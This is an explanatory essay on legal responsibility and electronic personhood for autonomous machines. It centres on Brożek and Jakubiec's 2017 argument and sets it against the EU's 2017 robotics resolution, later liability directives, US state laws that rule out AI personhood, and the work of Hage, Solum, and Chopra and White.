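# Brożek and Jakubiec (2017) on the Legal Responsibility of Autonomous Machines, and the Debate on Electronic Personhood

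## The European Parliament's 2017 proposal for electronic persons

In 2017 Bartosz Brożek and Marek Jakubiec, two legal philosophers from Kraków, published *On the legal responsibility of autonomous machines*. They argued that a legislature could make machines legally responsible for their own actions, but that such a law would not work because people do not see machines as authors of actions. That February, the European Parliament had asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider a similar measure that would give the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons".

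### Persons, agents and liability

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report by independent experts whom the Commission had convened as the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, gives a simple example of an accident that helps to define the terms. An AI-driven robot carries heavy parts around a factory. The sensors that control its path malfunction, and the robot leaves the building and runs into a passer-by on the street.

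Under fault-based liability, the passer-by recovers her losses only if she proves that somebody caused the accident intentionally or carelessly, for instance a technician who skipped maintenance. Under strict liability, she has to prove only that the robot caused her injury. Many European countries already apply strict liability to motor vehicles. Product liability, which the EU harmonised in 1985, is a narrower form of strict liability. The producer pays even if it was not careless, but the victim must prove that a defect in the product injured her.

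Now suppose that the sensors worked perfectly, but the robot had learned a new route from its own experience, which nobody could have foreseen. If no strict liability rule in that country covers factory robots, the passer-by may have nobody to sue. This is a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and existing law holds nobody responsible, though it seems somebody should be.

One conceivable way to close the gap is to hold the robot itself legally responsible for the injury. The robot would first have to become a legal person, meaning an entity with legal rights, duties or both. Human beings are legal persons, and so are companies, which can own property, sign contracts and incur debts. The robot would also have to be what Brożek and Jakubiec call a legal agent, an entity that can be legally responsible for its own actions. A legal person is not always a legal agent. A baby, for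 example, is a legal person and can inherit a house, but no court would order it to pay for a vase it had knocked over.

"Agent" has an older and quite different meaning in agency law, the rules under which one party (the agent) can bind another (the principal), for example by signing a contract for them. If the factory's software orders steel from a supplier, agency law is one place a lawyer would look to find out whether the factory has to pay, but it is of little use to the passer-by.

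### The resolution of 16 February 2017

The European Parliament set out its reasons in the recitals, the lettered paragraphs that open its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). According to recital AB, the more autonomous robots are, the less they can be considered "simple tools" of their makers, owners or users. This led the Parliament to question whether the ordinary liability rules were sufficient or whether new ones were needed to settle who is liable for a robot's acts when nobody can trace the cause to a specific human. Recital AA defines autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out without external control, and describes it as "of a purely technological nature". The argument was therefore about tracing causes and finding somebody to pay, and did not depend on robots being conscious or having a will.

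In recital AF, the Parliament went further and stated that the traditional rules "will not suffice" where a robot can take autonomous decisions, because they would not identify the party who owes compensation. This is hard to reconcile with recital AD, in which the Parliament acknowledged that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could already be strictly liable for what a robot does. Strict liability does not require anyone to have been careless, so if the factory's operator is strictly liable, the passer-by is compensated whatever the robot had taught itself. The Parliament made a fair case in the recitals that fault rules and the 1985 product rules would leave some victims with nothing, but it did not explain there why the remedy should be a new status for the robot rather than a wider strict liability rule for the people who use it.

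In paragraph 59, the Parliament called on the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions" when assessing the impact of a future law, and listed six options. Under the first, producers or owners of certain categories of robot would have to take out insurance, as car owners do. A compensation fund would pay where the insurance did not. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users could have limited liability if they contributed to the fund or jointly took out insurance. The Commission was also to decide between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot, and to consider a public register that would link each robot to its fund by an individual number. Anyone dealing with the robot could then look up who had paid into the fund and how far the cover went.

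The last option, in paragraph 59(f), is for the EU to create a special legal status for robots "in the long run". At least the most advanced autonomous machines could then count as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The option also includes "possibly applying electronic personality" to cases where robots make autonomous decisions or otherwise deal with third parties independently.

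The resolution did not change any law. The Parliament cannot normally introduce EU legislation itself, but it can ask the Commission for a proposal, which the Commission may decline to make. Paragraph 59(f) was also a weak request. The Parliament noted in paragraph 56 that, at least for the present, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". An annex lists what the Parliament wanted the proposed law to contain, and its passage on civil liability recommends compulsory insurance and a fund but does not mention electronic persons. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, an official summary, gives the vote as 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions. This count is a poor measure of how many members wanted electronic persons, because they were voting on a long text that also dealt with drones, care robots, jobs and a European robotics agency.

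The proposal was stronger in its first draft, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016). Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member who guided the proposal through the Legal Affairs Committee, presented it on 31 May 2016. The draft would have given electronic persons "specific rights and obligations", without the qualifiers "in the long run" and "possibly". Its recital S called for rules on how a machine can itself be responsible, "partly or entirely", for its acts. The compensation fund could receive investments, donations and payments made to robots for their services. The draft would also have reduced other parties' responsibility as a robot's autonomy grew.

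By January 2017 the committee had removed all of this. Its final text, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), already contains paragraph 59(f) in the wording that the full Parliament adopted three weeks later. The committee had also reversed the sentence about autonomy, which now said that the greater a robot's autonomy, the greater the responsibility of whoever trained it. But it dropped Delvaux's proposal that strict liability should be the rule, and left the Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management approach", which focuses on the person best able to minimise the risk. The final text was therefore weaker both on electronic persons and on strict liability, the most obvious alternative to them. According to Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019), Delvaux said afterwards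 that the aim had been to start a discussion about liability, not to present electronic personhood as the best solution.

### From the open letter to the new Product Liability Directive

The response was quick and mostly hostile. In April 2018, Cuddy (2018) reported in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* on an open letter to the Commission from more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics. They called the status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", said it was based on a picture of robots drawn from science fiction and sensational press announcements, and warned that it could breach human rights law. The RENFORCE Blog (2018) identifies Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, as the letter's author and reports another of its objections, that the proposal wrongly assumed humans could not be held liable for what self-learning robots do.

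Nevejans (2016) had already argued against electronic persons at greater length in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, a study of Delvaux's draft commissioned by the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. Nevejans argued that if a human being acts for the robot, as directors act for a company, the electronic person is an elaborate fiction that achieves nothing. If the robot is instead supposed to act in law by itself, it cannot, because a machine has no consciousness, feelings or will. Nevejans also asked which rights a robot would receive, and whether a farm robot might demand leave. The study concluded that insurance, perhaps together with a fund, would compensate victims better.

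That last point applied more strongly to the draft than to the adopted text, because the committee had removed the draft's reference to rights. The first half of the dilemma is also weaker than it looks. A company is a fiction with humans behind it, but it is still useful because it holds money that creditors and victims can claim. The usefulness of an electronic person would likewise depend on whether it held any money.

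The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies addressed this point in 2019. Its members accepted that a legal personality could in theory consist of duties alone, but they thought it would be of no practical use, because an electronic person would need assets to pay damages. They gave the example of a fully autonomous car that was itself liable. A victim would receive money only if someone paid for the car's insurance or gave it assets. If the assets fell short, the victim would seek compensation from whoever benefited from the car, and courts would resort to "piercing the electronic veil", as they sometimes do with companies whose owners use them to avoid liability. If the assets matched the cover that existing rules provide, personality would be a formality. Scholars repeatedly raise the related fear that electronic persons would shield humans from liability.

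The experts' argument is better than the open letter's, because they accepted that the law could create electronic persons and considered only what victims would gain. They found that the harm caused by even fully autonomous technology generally results from risks attributable to existing persons. Where harm could not be traced to such risks, they thought new duties for existing persons were a better answer than electronic personhood. This finding holds only "for the purposes of liability", and the experts took no position on whether an AI might one day sit on a company's board.

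The group recommended strict liability for the operator instead of electronic personhood. It defined the operator as the person who controls the risk of the technology and benefits from its use. A car may have two operators, the owner who chooses the journeys and the company that keeps updating the software and maps. Liability should then fall on the one with more control over the risk. The rule would cover machines that move in public spaces and can do serious harm, so it would generally not cover a robot bolted to a factory floor.

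The Parliament itself adopted this view within four years of suggesting electronic persons. In a resolution of 20 October 2020, which the German member Axel Voss drafted, it called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, as the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* recounts, and stated that giving AI systems legal personality was not necessary.

The Commission's draft AI Liability Directive of September 2022 kept fault as the basis of liability rather than making operators strictly liable. It eased the victim's burden of proof by requiring courts, under certain conditions, to presume the causal link unless the defendant rebutted it. In its work programme for 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the draft because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so later that year.

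The EU did adopt a new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, in October 2024. It replaces the 1985 directive for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the new directive, software, including AI systems, counts as a product. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. The court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim has shown that it is likely. These rules address much of what worried the Parliament in 2017, and every defendant under them is a human being or an existing kind of legal person, usually a company.

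### American laws against personhood

In the United States, several state legislatures have gone further and ruled out electronic persons in advance. Idaho did so first, in 2022. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, quotes the statute: "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". In 2024, Utah prohibited governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. Both states kept personhood for companies.

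The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists North Dakota's 2023 law with the other two, but Liebman points out that the legislature removed the prohibition before passing the bill, leaving a general definition of "person". In Tennessee, SB 837 passed the Senate by 26 to 6 and the House by 93 to 2 in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Personhood Bill SB 837 2026* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Governor Bill Lee signed it, though The Regulatory Review still counted it as pending in June. Oklahoma's House approved a similar bill by 94 to 2 in March. Bills were also pending in Ohio, Missouri, South Carolina and Washington. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AI systems "nonsentient".

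The sponsors have talked mostly about human standing and less about accidents. Cody Maynard, who introduced the Oklahoma bill, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, as Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports. Tammy Nichols, the sponsor in Idaho, told Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, that the law protects natural rights and individual accountability. Yet a ban on personhood does not settle whom the passer-by can sue. A Californian law that Kalantry describes comes closer to addressing her problem. It bars defendants from arguing in a civil case that the AI acted autonomously, which removes one way a responsibility gap can arise without addressing the AI's legal status.

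As of December 2026, the passer-by cannot sue the robot in any EU country or American state. If she lives in the EU and the robot was on the market before 9 December, her claim against the producer falls under the 1985 rules. For a newer robot, she can recover under the new directive if the court finds or presumes a defect. If there was no defect, her claim depends on the national law of the place where she was standing, which may make the factory strictly liable or may still require her to prove that somebody was careless.

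## Brożek and Jakubiec's argument that machines cannot be legal agents

Brożek and Jakubiec's *On the legal responsibility of autonomous machines* appeared online in *Artificial Intelligence and Law* on 31 August 2017, six months after the Parliament's vote. It belongs to a special issue on "machine law", which also contains an article by Jaap Hage, a legal theorist at Maastricht, and one by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. All of these authors accepted that a legislature could make a machine legally responsible. Hage thought this might sometimes be useful, while Bryson, Diamantis and Grant opposed personhood for machines because they thought it would do more harm than good. Brożek and Jakubiec thought such a law would have no effect in practice.

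Brożek and Jakubiec do not cite the Parliament's resolution or two earlier works on the same question, Lawrence Solum's 1992 article and Samir Chopra and Laurence White's 2011 book. The omission of the resolution matters most, because they discuss responsibility in general and never consider a robot backed by insurance or a fund.

Brożek and Jakubiec take their definition of an autonomous machine from a 1997 paper by Stan Franklin and Art Graesser. Such a machine is reactive (it responds in good time to changes in its surroundings), self-controlling (no other agent directly controls what it does), goal-oriented (it does more than react) and temporally continuous (it keeps running). The factory robot that ran into the passer-by has all four properties, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner. These properties are only a minimum, and some machines can also talk, learn or give the impression of a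 personality. Brożek and Jakubiec intend their conclusion to cover those machines too, so they have to defend it for the most humanlike machine anyone can imagine.

Their argument has seven steps:

1. Restrictivism is the view that machines can never be legally responsible because they lack some property such as consciousness or free will. It is false, because intention and free will are things that people attribute to one another.
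2. Permissivism is the view that the law can make anything at all a legal person or a legal agent. It is false as well, because a law will not work unless the people it addresses can understand it.
3. People understand responsibility through folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires, intentions and free will. The law cannot depart far from that practice.
4. Companies are not a counterexample, because a human being always stands behind a company.
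5. A law that made machines responsible would therefore work only if people could see machines as real agents.
6. People do not see machines that way once they know what they are dealing with.
7. Such a law would therefore remain in the books.

### Hage's theory of attributed responsibility

Nevejans's objection that a robot cannot act in law by itself is restrictivist. Brożek and Jakubiec reject such arguments by relying on Hage, who distinguished two views of agency. On the realist view, an intention exists in the world whether or not anybody notices it. On the attributivist view, which Hage defended, people ascribe intentions to one another. If a person's act is understandable and nothing external seems to have forced it, others assume the person meant to do it. They also treat the act as free unless they find a cause they regard as an excuse.

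Hage preferred this view because science explains bodily movements by other physical events, including events in the brain, leaving nothing to be explained by the experience of willing. Attribution depends on people's minds, so people could in principle attribute acts, and responsibility for them, to anything.

Hage rejected the reply that humans, unlike machines, deserve their liability because they could have acted otherwise. His example is a driver called Claude, who causes an accident while his children quarrel in the back seat. If every fact about Claude and the moment counts, including the quarrel, then either he could not have acted otherwise or what he did was random. To find that he could have avoided the accident, a court has to ignore the quarrel and consider only his general ability to drive. Its finding about his capacities is then another attribution, not an independent reason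 to blame him. Hage concluded that only good consequences, not desert, can justify holding a human or a machine liable.

Whether holding a machine liable would have good consequences depends on the machine. A programmer who knew the law would hold a program liable might write a more careful one, and a sophisticated program might take its own liability into account. In an earlier working paper, *Should Autonomous Agents Be Liable for What They Do?* (2016), Hage gave a "guardedly affirmative" answer on whether such liability is desirable. By 2017 Hage had left the question open and added that making programmers or users liable might work better.

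Brożek and Jakubiec built their case on the fact that most people do not believe that machines are real agents. Hage also noticed this, and conceded that liability for machines would therefore do little to satisfy people who want wrongdoers to bear the consequences, which is one purpose of liability. Hage treated this as one disadvantage among several considerations, while Brożek and Jakubiec considered it decisive.

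Hage's theory gives Brożek and Jakubiec good grounds for rejecting restrictivism, but they overstate what follows from it. They argue that if intention and free will are only attributions, they cannot be necessary conditions of responsibility. But ownership is also an attribution, and a woman must still own a house to leave it to her daughter. The theory rules out requiring that a defendant have free will independently of what anybody thinks, but it still allows a requirement that people be willing to attribute free will to the defendant. Brożek and Jakubiec go on to defend something very close to the latter.

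### Law in books and law in action

Permissivists think the law is a flexible tool that could make a stone, a river or a comet responsible for its actions. This view has some historical support, since legal systems have withheld legal status from slaves and granted it to the Whanganui River in New Zealand. Hage accepts this view, as do Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, and they add only that a legislature should first consider the consequences. Brożek and Jakubiec wanted a limit on this flexibility that comes from the concept of responsibility itself.

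Brożek and Jakubiec draw on the American jurist Roscoe Pound's 1910 distinction between law in books and law in action. Law in books consists of statutes, court rulings and other legal documents, while law in action consists of the rules that courts actually enforce. A legislature can enact any rule it likes, but Brożek and Jakubiec argue that a rule becomes law in action only under certain conditions, one of which is that the people it addresses can understand it.

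Brożek and Jakubiec's own example of a law that is hard to understand is tax law, which people often cannot follow without a professional adviser. But tax law is plainly law in action, since authorities collect the money and courts enforce the rules. A rule can evidently work if advisers, insurers and judges understand it and everyone else knows roughly what they have to pay. Brożek and Jakubiec also appeal to the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, who held that law is binding only if the legal system is by and large effective. That condition applies to the system as a whole, and one unused rule about robots would not make the system ineffective.

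### Folk psychology and the party of brain states

Brożek and Jakubiec think that people would not understand a law that held machines responsible, because the law takes its concept of responsibility from folk psychology. Scientists often describe behaviour differently. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, for example, holds that people make moral judgments through quick intuitions absorbed from their culture, and usually reason afterwards to justify them. Yet someone deciding whether to blame a neighbour cannot observe these processes, and has to think about what the neighbour wanted, believed and intended. Criminal lawyers do much the same when they ask whether a defendant had a guilty mind, or acted knowingly, maliciously or with a specific intent.

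To show what would happen if the law gave up these concepts, Brożek and Jakubiec imagine a country in which the Solemn Party of Eliminative Materialism wins an election. Eliminative materialism, a doctrine associated with the philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland, holds that beliefs and desires do not exist and that brain science will replace talk of them. The party rewrites the criminal code so that a person commits an offence by having elevated blood pressure in the prefrontal cortex and certain other parts of the brain, rather than by acting with intention, recklessness or negligence. The rule that excused self-defence now excuses anyone with a raised level of the hormone oxytocin. Brożek and Jakubiec say the result would be chaos even if the science were flawless, because nobody could understand the law.

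Brożek and Jakubiec are probably right about that country, but the party there abolished the concept of intention for everybody, whereas a law on responsible machines would add a new kind of defendant and leave the criminal code unchanged for human beings. People can also understand some physiological rules. Many countries make it an offence to drive with more than a set amount of alcohol in the blood, and drivers understand this well enough to leave the car at home. The thought experiment shows that a legal system needs some folk psychology, but not how far one particular rule can depart from it.

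Most of their legal examples also come from criminal law, where intention matters a great deal. The passer-by wants compensation, and strict liability does not depend on anyone's beliefs or intentions. The Parliament's proposal also concerned damages, not punishment. Brożek and Jakubiec could answer that strict liability still falls on someone who chose to run a risk, such as the owner of a car, and that people accept it for this reason. This answer is plausible, but they do not give it, and it would need its own argument. As it stands, their case is much stronger against convicting a robot of assault than against making it liable for a hospital bill.

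Their remark that folk psychology varies between cultures raises a further difficulty. They cite a 1994 study in which Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng compared newspaper coverage of mass murder. Chinese reporters at *The World Journal* mentioned that a gunman had recently lost his job and that his supervisor was his enemy. American reporters at *The New York Times* wrote about a killer's short temper and enthusiasm for martial arts. If people explain actions so differently, a law holding machines responsible might make sense to the public in one country and not in another, yet Brożek and Jakubiec draw a single conclusion for everyone.

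### Why companies are not a precedent

The obvious objection is that courts order companies to pay damages every day, although hardly anyone thinks that a company has free will. Brożek and Jakubiec reply that the law has practical reasons for this. For example, a patient who catches an infection in hospital may be unable to find out which employee was careless, even though the infection clearly came from the hospital's work. The hospital can also usually afford to pay more than a nurse can. But some human being always performed the acts, even if nobody can identify that person. They describe corporate responsibility as a "prosthesis" that helps the law reach a just result faster.

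They also draw evidence from criminal law. Germany does not prosecute companies, and France and Poland do so only if somebody identifies the individual who committed the offence on the company's behalf. But an autonomous machine's actions would not lead directly to any human, so the law would have to treat the machine as a real actor.

The strength of this reply depends on what it means for a human to stand behind something. If it means that people set the thing up, run it and profit from it, then people also stand behind the factory robot, much as the Commission's expert group argued. If it means that a human performed the harmful act, the reply does distinguish the robot from the hospital. But the patient wins her case without anyone identifying that human, so it is hard to see why his existence should make the rule comprehensible to her. The evidence from Germany, France and Poland again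 concerns crime, not compensation.

### Mr Y

If companies are no precedent, the argument depends on whether people can see a machine as a real agent. Brożek and Jakubiec ask readers to imagine meeting Mr Y, an intelligent and likeable man who helps his friends and talks well. He behaves with dignity when his hot-headed employer mistreats him, and his friends feel sorry for him. Then they learn that he is an android. His algorithms calculate the right reaction to every social situation, imitate pain and sorrow, and hide that he is far better at chess than any human.

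Brożek and Jakubiec believe most people would now change their attitude. They would see no reason to pity Mr Y, who feels nothing, or to be grateful to him, since he sacrificed nothing by helping. He would be "as blameworthy for his deeds as a falling stone" that injures a passer-by. If people would not blame even Mr Y, they would hardly blame machines that resemble humans less.

This is a guess about what most people would think. Brożek and Jakubiec present it as their own belief and did not survey anyone. The friends in the story also learn at the same time that Mr Y is a machine, that he has no feelings and that he is "purely deterministic". A reader who stops blaming him might do so for any of these reasons, and people might judge a machine differently if it had a random element or if they believed it had feelings. People can also blame someone without pitying him, as they readily do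 with a swindler who feels no remorse.

Brożek and Jakubiec consider one piece of evidence against their conclusion, a classic experiment on the tendency to see intentions in inanimate things. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 undergraduate women a silent film of about two and a half minutes, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. Asked to write down what happened, only one viewer described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. The others saw living beings, mostly people, and 19 told a connected story, often about two men fighting over a woman.

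In a second experiment, Heider and Simmel told 36 other women to interpret the shapes as persons. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive, bad-tempered, a bully or something similar. Even viewers who thought the other two shapes had provoked the triangle by teasing it usually described it as a bully. These answers show that people can fit a thing into a story about wrongdoing even when it hardly resembles a human being. The women were following instructions, so their answers do not prove that they really held the triangle responsible for anything.

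Brożek and Jakubiec reply that people may see intentions in a shape during a short film, but are unlikely to ascribe goals and beliefs to inanimate objects systematically. They support this with Sandra Okita and Daniel Schwartz's 2006 study of children and toy robots. As they read it, children become less inclined to treat robots as living, intelligent agents as they grow older, which suggests that growing up in a culture teaches people not to see robots as such agents. Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues (2009), in *Does The Design Of A Robot Influence Its Animacy and Perceived Intelligence?*, summarise the same study more cautiously, saying that children slowly change the characteristics by which they judge whether a toy robot is alive.

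Later research shows that children distinguish between being alive and having a mind. Kim, Yi and Lee (2019), in *Between living and nonliving*, showed films of a small humanoid robot to 120 Korean children aged three to five. The older children were less likely to call it alive, and most four-year-olds understood that it lacked biological properties. Yet even some five-year-olds judged whether it could think or feel by how well it responded to the person in the film. Severson and Carlson (2010), in *Behaving as or behaving as if?*, review a study of robot dogs in which only 21% of children aged 7 to 15 said that the dog was alive, but 74% said that it could have feelings and 90% that it would be wrong to destroy it. The answers did not vary significantly with age, which fits poorly with the claim that children learn to exclude robots as they grow up.

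How human a robot looks also seems to make a difference. According to *Preschoolers' anthropomorphizing of robots*, five-year-olds tended to deny that a non-humanoid robot could think, feel or be alive, but answered no better than chance about a humanoid one. This fits Brożek and Jakubiec's assumption that people would be even less willing to see agency in machines that look less human than Mr Y.

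The best evidence for their verdict comes from studies of adults. Flanagan and Kushnir (2022), in *Children’s Developing Beliefs About Agency and Free Will*, conclude from several studies that adults generally do not attribute free will to robots. In one study, they described a robot programmed to play science games and a child who liked playing them, then introduced a playmate whom the games made cry. Adults expected the child, but not the robot, to take this into account. Children aged five to seven were evenly divided about what the robot would do.

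Flanagan and Kushnir also list exceptions, saying that adults are willing to treat a robot as a humanlike agent when it behaves unexpectedly or when they have to judge quickly. A robot that injures someone by taking a route nobody foresaw is behaving unexpectedly, so the first exception could well apply to the cases that create responsibility gaps. Courts, however, have months to consider these cases, so they don't have to judge quickly.

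Adults' behaviour also differs from their stated views. Severson and Carlson describe experiments in which people gave a computer tutor politer feedback when the computer itself asked for it than when they filled in a paper form. The same people said it was inappropriate to attribute human traits to computers. Being polite to a computer is very different from wanting to sue it, but an argument about law in action should give conduct at least as much weight as stated opinions.

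Folk psychology may even have encouraged the idea of responsible machines. According to *Legal dispositionism and artificially intelligent attributions*, the European Parliament treated AI systems in 2017 as intelligent, autonomous beings, comparable to the Golem of Prague and Frankenstein's monster, but by 2020 it treated them as software that humans had programmed to act within set limits. The article attributes the earlier view to folk "dispositionism", the habit of explaining events by the character of whoever acted and not by the circumstances, as when newspaper readers blame a killing on the killer's temper. If this is right, the same habit led politicians to look for the cause of an accident inside the robot.

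Overall, the research supports Brożek and Jakubiec on free will, at least for adults who know they are dealing with a machine and have time to reflect. It gives much less support to their claim that people will not systematically ascribe goals and beliefs to machines. Hage pointed out that the easiest way to explain why a self-driving car brakes or takes a detour is to say it wants to reach its destination and knows the road is blocked. Neither Mr Y nor these studies settle whether people could accept a liable robot on that basis, without thinking it had free will.

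### What "cannot" means

Brożek and Jakubiec state their conclusion more strongly than their argument supports. They write that machines "cannot be granted the status of legal agents", but in the next sentence they say that granting it is quite possible from a technical point of view. They argue that a legislature could pass a law granting this status, but that courts and citizens would not put it into practice. This is a prediction, and it cannot be tested in the EU or the United States because neither has such a law.

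They also say that their claim is descriptive and conceptual, and does not depend on any theory of what a moral agent ought to be. Some utilitarians argue that machines cannot be responsible because they cannot suffer when punished, and Kantians require an agent to be capable of autonomous reasoning. For Brożek and Jakubiec, the capacity for feeling matters only because ordinary people regard it as part of being an agent. They can therefore say that Mr Y "does not really feel" pain without returning to restrictivism, provided they are reporting how most people would reason. But in the passage, they present his lack of feeling as a fact and a reason for withholding sympathy.

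Finally, they accept that folk psychology may change. People once treated animals, rivers and volcanoes as actors in their social world, and might one day regard robots as full moral and legal agents. In 2017 Brożek and Jakubiec thought this was far off and would take a long time, but did not say how anyone could tell it was happening. Severson and Carlson had already proposed a way to find out. They expected that children who grew up with more sophisticated robots might be more likely than earlier generations to see them as "subjects" of a unique kind. They suggested following several age groups over a number of years to separate the effect of growing older from that of being born later.

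## Solum, Chopra and White, and Bryson, Diamantis and Grant on the same question

Brożek and Jakubiec thought it would be a long time before people saw machines as responsible agents. Lawrence Solum, an American law professor, had also looked to everyday attitudes for an answer 25 years earlier, but he thought they could change once people dealt with capable machines daily. No such machines existed then, so in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) he invented two legal cases, one in which somebody appoints an AI as a trustee and another in which an AI claims rights under the US Constitution.

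### Solum's trustee

A trustee manages property for someone else's benefit, for example by investing a dead man's savings and paying the income to his widow. Solum imagined a program taking over this job in three stages. At first it does the routine work for a human trustee, who makes the final decisions. Then people who set up trusts start telling the trustee to follow the program's investment advice, perhaps because trusts do worse when the human overrides it. Finally, someone sets up a trust with no human trustee, to save the fee or avoid the risk of embezzlement.

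One objection is that the program could not answer for a breach of its duties, because it owns nothing and cannot go to prison. Solum replied that it could take out insurance, which might even cost less than a human trustee's. Insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing, but the program he had in mind could not steal, so there would be nothing to deter. He had more trouble with the view that punishment should give wrongdoers what they deserve, since it hardly makes sense to say that a trust program deserves to suffer.

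This is close to what Brożek and Jakubiec later said about Mr Y, the android whose friends stop blaming him once they know what he is. In a footnote, Solum suggested that a program that feels no temptation may not have duties in the ordinary moral sense, and he left open whether to create a new legal category for such systems. He also thought the difficulty over punishment pointed to a deeper problem with making such a program a legal person, because people's ideas of competence at a job are tied to their ideas of responsibility and desert. But if the program only invests carelessly, the main purpose of liability is to compensate the widow, which insurance does.

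The other objection is that a program lacks judgment. Solum took an example from a standard American statement of trust law, in which a trust requires the trustee to buy Imperial Russian bonds and a revolution then makes them worthless. A program might keep buying them because the price was low. A trustee may also have to be fair to both a widow who needs more income now and a son who will inherit the capital, or decide when to settle a lawsuit. Careful drafting can avoid some of these problems. But Solum found no category in American law for trustees who handle only simple trusts, so a program would have to be a competent general-purpose trustee. It would not have to run every conceivable trust, since many people could not do that well either. He thought a program that could pass the Turing test, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a human being by typed conversation, would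 be more than good enough.

Solum thought that whether the program had an inner mental life was "simply not a useful question in this context", and that the law should ask whether it could do the job. Brożek and Jakubiec would add that people must be able to see the program as the author of its actions, but it is not obvious why a widow would need to see her insured trustee that way.

### Solum's second case and Mr Y

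In Solum's second case, an AI sues its owner under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. Competence is no longer enough, because the AI seeks protection for its own sake. The owner can argue that the AI lacks something persons have, such as a soul, consciousness, intentionality (the capacity for thoughts that are about something), feelings, interests or free will.

Solum rejected the arguments about souls and interests because they depend on religious beliefs or ideas of the good life that citizens do not share, and courts should not decide cases on such grounds. He answered the argument about free will by saying that human actions have causes too. He thought the most plausible view is that an action is free if it results from conscious reasoning and deliberation, and that an AI might be capable of this. Brożek and Jakubiec, by contrast, mention that Mr Y is deterministic as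 though this counted against him.

Solum gave great weight to people's experience with AIs when considering consciousness, intentionality and feelings. He expected judges and jurors to be sceptical at first, but inclined to believe the claimant if the AIs they met in ordinary life behaved in ways that only conscious beings had behaved before. They might already say that the AI driving their car "knows all the good shortcuts". The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance, treating a system as having beliefs and goals because doing so predicts its behaviour well. Solum accepted that the stance was not enough by itself, since people also take it towards their cats, which have no constitutional rights.

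The story of Mr Y is a poor guide to what Solum's jurors would think, although the verdict on him looks like the opposite of Solum's prediction. Mr Y's friends take him for a human being and then discover that he has deceived them, whereas Solum's jurors have always known that they are dealing with machines and have got used to them. People might well react more coldly to a friend unmasked as an android than to an android that had never pretended to be human.

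Solum also considered a machine very like Mr Y, an AI that produces only the outward symptoms of consciousness. He wrote that if cognitive science showed this was all it did, the discovery would probably settle the question. He could therefore agree with Brożek and Jakubiec about Mr Y, whom they describe as feeling nothing, without agreeing about machines in general. If an AI's behaviour and underlying processes both resembled a human's, Solum thought there would be very good reason to treat it as a person.

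Solum offered his view of future attitudes only as a prediction, so it has no better evidence than theirs. It is also mainly about rights rather than responsibility. A jury could decide that an AI was conscious and still not hold it responsible for an accident, just as people believe that babies feel pain but do not blame them for breaking things.

### Chopra and White on contracts made by programs

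Samir Chopra, of Brooklyn College, and Laurence White, of Britain's Financial Services Authority, started with an existing problem. An online shop might sell a lamp while its owner is asleep. A contract traditionally needs two parties who agree on its terms and intend to be legally bound. The program that made the sale is not a legal person, so it cannot be a party, and the owner does not know about the sale. If the program also negotiates the price, it is even harder to say that the owner agreed to it.

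Their book, which Chopra and White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), extended to accidents and personhood, grew out of earlier work on this problem. In a conference paper seven years before, Chopra and White, in *Artificial Agents*, compared five solutions:

1. Courts treat the program as a mere tool, like a telephone, and the owner is bound by whatever it does.
2. The owner makes a standing offer to the whole world, as the operator of a vending machine does, and the customer accepts it by using the program.
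3. Courts ask what a reasonable customer would take the owner to have intended, and ignore what the owner actually had in mind.
4. The program is the owner's agent under agency law, but not a legal person.
5. The program is both an agent and a legal person.

They expected courts to keep treating programs as tools for some time because it was convenient, and perhaps to turn to agency law as programs became more sophisticated. Under agency law, an agent can bind the principal within its actual authority, which is what the principal has permitted it to do, and within its apparent authority, which is what the principal has led others to believe it may do.

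Chopra and White addressed the objection that a program has no legal power to consent because it is not a person. They replied that Roman slaves made contracts for their masters without being legal persons. This shows that a legal system can allow non-persons to act as agents, but not that existing law does. The standard American definition of agency requires the agent to be a person, so courts or legislatures would have to change the rule. Chopra acknowledged in his Communications of the ACM column, *Rights For Autonomous Artificial Agents?*, that programs would need some legal standing.

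Another objection is that a program lacks the intellectual capacity to exchange promises. Chopra and White answered it with the intentional stance. They argued that if a sales program sends the buyer the correct details and updates the seller's records, it has done everything a court would look for in a human telephone clerk. They did not see how else a court could decide whether the program had the right intentions. Brożek and Jakubiec doubt that people will systematically ascribe goals and beliefs to machines, but Chopra and White's solution requires only that judges do so when they interpret a sale.

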